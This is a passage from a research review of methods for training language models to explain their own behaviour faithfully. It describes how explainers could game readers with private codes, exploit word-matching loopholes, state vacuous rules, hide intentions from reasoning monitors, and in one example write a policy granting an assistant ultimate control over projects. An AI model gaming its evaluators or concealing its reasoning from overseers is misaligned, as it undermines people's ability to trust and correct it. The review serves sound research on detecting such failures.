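$$-\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\alpha\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i)-(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y_i\mid e_i)\Big)$$

where *p* is the reader's probability for the model's answer and α sets the balance. The first term rewards explanations that help a reader who has the input, and the second penalizes explanations that give away the answer alone. In one setting, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. With the more stable of two training methods, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1.

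This penalty doesn't catch an explanation that reveals the answer only to a reader who also has the question. Suppose every question has two options of different lengths, and the explainer starts with "Clearly" when it chose the longer one and "Here" when it chose the shorter one. This code would do very well on both the training loss and the adjusted score. Hase and colleagues' results show no sign of such a code, though the penalty would favour it over stating the answer openly.

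In 2024, researchers at OpenAI also used a reader that adapts. They trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check, and they retrained the weaker model between rounds. The more recent experiments described here keep the reader fixed or use none, and most test explanations on changed inputs.

### Rewarding predictions about changed inputs

Restating the answer is no help to a reader who already has it and must predict what the model would answer to a different question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A predictor *P* receives the original input *x*, the model's answer *y* and a changed input $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$, first without the explanation *e* and then with it:

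$$\hat y_{\mathrm{cf}}^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\mathrm{cf}}),\qquad \hat y_{\mathrm{cf}}^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often than the first. This comparison can reveal a misleading explanation. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, though someone who believed the stated reason would have predicted no change.

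Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a reward for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In their main setting, the original two-option question contains a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed question omits it. Another language model, which doesn't change during training, reads the reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to the question without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, a copy of the first model without this training rewrites the reasoning to state whether the hint mattered, trying up to ten times until the reader predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

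Successful reasoning must show a reader when a hint influenced the answer, without suggesting influence that wasn't there. Hase and Potts measure this with the geometric mean of the success rates on these two requirements. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the share of influential hints that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A comparison reader that received only the answer did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

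In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model writes in its reasoning that the act is minor and answers "no". After training, it first writes that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then that it will adjust its response to the user's view. That "yes" correctly predicts the model's answer when the hint is removed. The test doesn't establish whether the moral reasons in the text had any effect.

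The gains extended to hints and datasets that Hase and Potts had kept out of training. But training on hints that marked an option as *wrong* raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints that recommended an option.

They also tested more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", and the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. On the remaining two, the reader also improved without the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict.

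A model that explains itself can also improve its score by changing its behaviour to fit the explanation. This can't happen in the selector experiments, where the labels stay fixed. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to cases where the reasoning helps the reader can make the model follow hints more often, because it usually followed a hint in those cases. They chose a weight that kept the rate of hint-following roughly constant in their larger models.

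Another experiment put the hint in the changed question instead of the original. The model then had to describe how it would react to a hint it had not seen, so it had to guess which kind of hint to discuss. Hase and Potts suggest that the same difficulty may explain the small gains for general changes.

### Rewards that need no reader

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a hint into a question and compare the model's explanation directly with the effect of the insertion. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's answer about the person's motive from helping to taking credit. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and the word changed the answer, or if neither is true, and 0 otherwise.

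The paper measures the correlation between an edit's influence on a model and whether the model mentions the edit. For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, and up to 0.691 on tasks not used in training. But it reports the same three figures for a separate experiment, in which models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the edit had influenced them. At least one set may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

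Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways to game the reward. Explanations didn't copy more of the prompt, but they became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the edit. The model can also get the reward while denying the influence, because a program detects mentions by matching forms of the inserted word. "The word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" counts as a mention. The influence labels also come from the model before training. If the model's answers drift towards those labels during training, the score can rise without more honest disclosure. Cheah and colleagues did not measure this drift.

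Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied that drift in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They trained models to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?", using correct answers computed from the model as it was before this training. A penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original, but some behaviour still changed. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

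They also replaced activations in the model and measured how this changed its answers and its explanations. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same computation as the answer. Part of the correlation could arise because the same words in the prompt matter for both, but that would apply to the comparison model too.

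Karvonen and colleagues used a wider range of edits. By investigating surprising responses, they collected tens of thousands of claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour, each with a measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer "yes" or "no" when given such claims about their own responses. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 when it was given the same transcripts.

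That success doesn't require a model to inspect itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe their internal features, the causal structure of their activations and the influence of particular input words, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other model was more capable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on a wider range of tasks.

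Training on written explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no claims. Karvonen and colleagues taught the models to reproduce an investigator's report, including its causes and supporting experiments, and gave the resulting explanations to five readers. Weak readers predicted the effect of an edit better with the explanations than with the transcript alone, but strong readers predicted it worse. The models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong.

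In one test, users described a conflict and said who they thought was at fault. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference. The model had learned to give this kind of explanation, but had learned little about when it was true.

Other work takes its training signal from interpretability tools or from edits to the text. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds target explanations around words that an attribution method marks as influential. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because the truly faithful explanation is unknown. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains why a reward model prefers one response to another. It proposes features of the text that an edit can strengthen, weaken or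 remove, and trains the explainer on feedback from such edits.

### Rules that a model states about itself

A model can also describe its behaviour in general, before anyone asks about a particular case. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward agreement between such descriptions and what the model does. In a simple test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads. For a sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails, a stated probability *p* earns

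$$\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, it gets a reward of −0.611 for stating 0.7 and −0.693 for stating 0.5. The reward is highest at 0.7, which is the most accurate description. On coins kept out of this training, the R² between stated and produced probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In the harder test, the model received a category of requests, such as those about privacy, and stated a rule for what it would and wouldn't write. A jury of eight language models, each prompted differently, then decided whether its response to an actual request followed the rule. Early versions converged on principles such as "be safe" for every category. The jury could accept these, but they hardly help anyone predict what the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for concrete criteria and gave the jurors conflicting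 moral outlooks, so that a vague rule would be less likely to satisfy all of them.

The rules became concrete, but not always relevant. For requests about an AI's identity and human control over AI, one trained model's stated rule was to refuse instructions for hacking credit card systems or committing physical harm. The model's behaviour had not changed, but its rule had become so narrow that almost no response could violate it. When a user asked for a company policy that gave the assistant ultimate control over projects, the model wrote one. All eight judges found this response consistent with the rule, although they had been told to reject rules that did not concern the request.

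Pres and colleagues tested the rules with a different reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests that each rule implied the model would refuse. The share that the model did refuse rose from 36% to 92%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because each rule determines which requests are used to test it. A rule that forbids only severe harms leads Gemini to write extreme requests, which the model would probably refuse anyway. They also used a subset of this test to choose training settings.

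Another test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini wrote without reading the rules. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without its rule. Before training, the rules made the predictions slightly worse. After training, they closed 81% of the gap between Gemini's accuracy without a rule and perfect accuracy. For example, if Gemini had been right 70% of the time without a rule, it would have been right about 94% of the time with one. This is stronger evidence that the rules are informative, though a narrow rule may help mainly by showing that the model rarely refuses.

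### Do the conditions for a code hold?

An explainer can develop a code when it knows the answer, training rewards the reader's success, the message has spare capacity, and the reader adapts or has habits the explainer can exploit. The table applies these conditions to the main training schemes.

| Training scheme | Knows the answer the reader must give | Reward for reader's success | Spare capacity | Reader adapts or has exploitable habits |
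|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, joint training | yes, or can infer it | yes, minus leakage | yes | adapts |
| Hase and Potts, hints | can often infer it | yes | yes | fixed, but may have habits |
| Hase and Potts, general changes | rarely, since it can't foresee the question | yes | yes | fixed, but may have habits |
| Pres and colleagues, stated rules | no, only the category | yes | yes | fixed, with habits that training exploited |
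| Cheah and colleagues, inserted words | can infer the influence | no, a word match | little that counts | a loophole in the matching rule |
| Karvonen and colleagues, yes-or-no claims | must infer it | no | none | no reader |
| Karvonen and colleagues, written reports | must infer it | no | yes | no reader in training |
| Guo and colleagues, effects of removing text | must infer it | no | little | no reader |
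| Li and colleagues, internal computations | may have access to it | no | yes | no reader |

Only the joint training from 2020 clearly meets all four conditions. Most of the later schemes would not reward a private code. A fixed reader can't learn that "Clearly" stands for the longer option, and a model trained on target explanations has no reader to send a code to.

Pretraining also offers some protection against private codes, since a pretrained model starts out using words in their ordinary sense. But Dingeto's verbalizers developed such codes despite a warm start, so a fixed reader probably protects more.

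Some questions about changed inputs also make a code harder to use. A paragraph can easily hold the 20 bits needed to encode the model's answers to 20 edits of a two-option question, but the model would have to foresee the edits and work out its answer to each. If the edit always removes a hint, the model can foresee it and needs only one bit to indicate whether its answer would change. Hase and Potts got their largest gains in this setting. Those gains are real, since they wanted the model to admit accurately that the hint mattered, but the results don't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

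A fixed reader can still have weaknesses. Hsia and colleagues fooled a fixed evaluator by choosing words that suited a verdict already reached, and the judges in *Self-CTRL* accepted an irrelevant rule. Separate research has found that penalizing a model for what a monitor reads in its reasoning text can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Training on simulatability therefore seems more likely to produce one-sided and incomplete explanations than secret codes, although Llama 3 also gave incomplete explanations in the STRIPE-X test without such training.

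### Designing better tests

A developer who trains an explainer on a reader's success should test it with readers that were not used in training. Pres and colleagues did this with Gemini. In Hase and Potts's main experiments, one reader appears to score both the training examples and the results, so part of the gain could be specific to that reader. The new readers should also vary in ability. Karvonen and colleagues would have called their written explanations a success if they had tested only weak readers.

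The tests should ask about changed inputs and compare a reader that has the explanation with one that has the original answer but no explanation. It is best to choose the changes without reference to the explanation, because otherwise an explanation that states a narrow rule could get an easier test. The changes should also vary enough that the model can't prepare for just one type. For example, if a hint changes the answer in only half the cases, the test will expose a model that always attributes its answer to the hint.

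Developers should keep some tests out of both the reward and the choice of training settings. Hints against an option exposed a weakness in Hase and Potts's method that hints in favour of one did not. In Cheah and colleagues' study, training Llama on inserted words produced a correlation of only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Developers also need to track the model's ordinary answers during training, since a rising score may mean the model has become more predictable or more easily swayed by hints. Penalising changes in behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did, is one way to limit this. Karvonen and colleagues' similar penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not make the model better at predicting the effects of edits.
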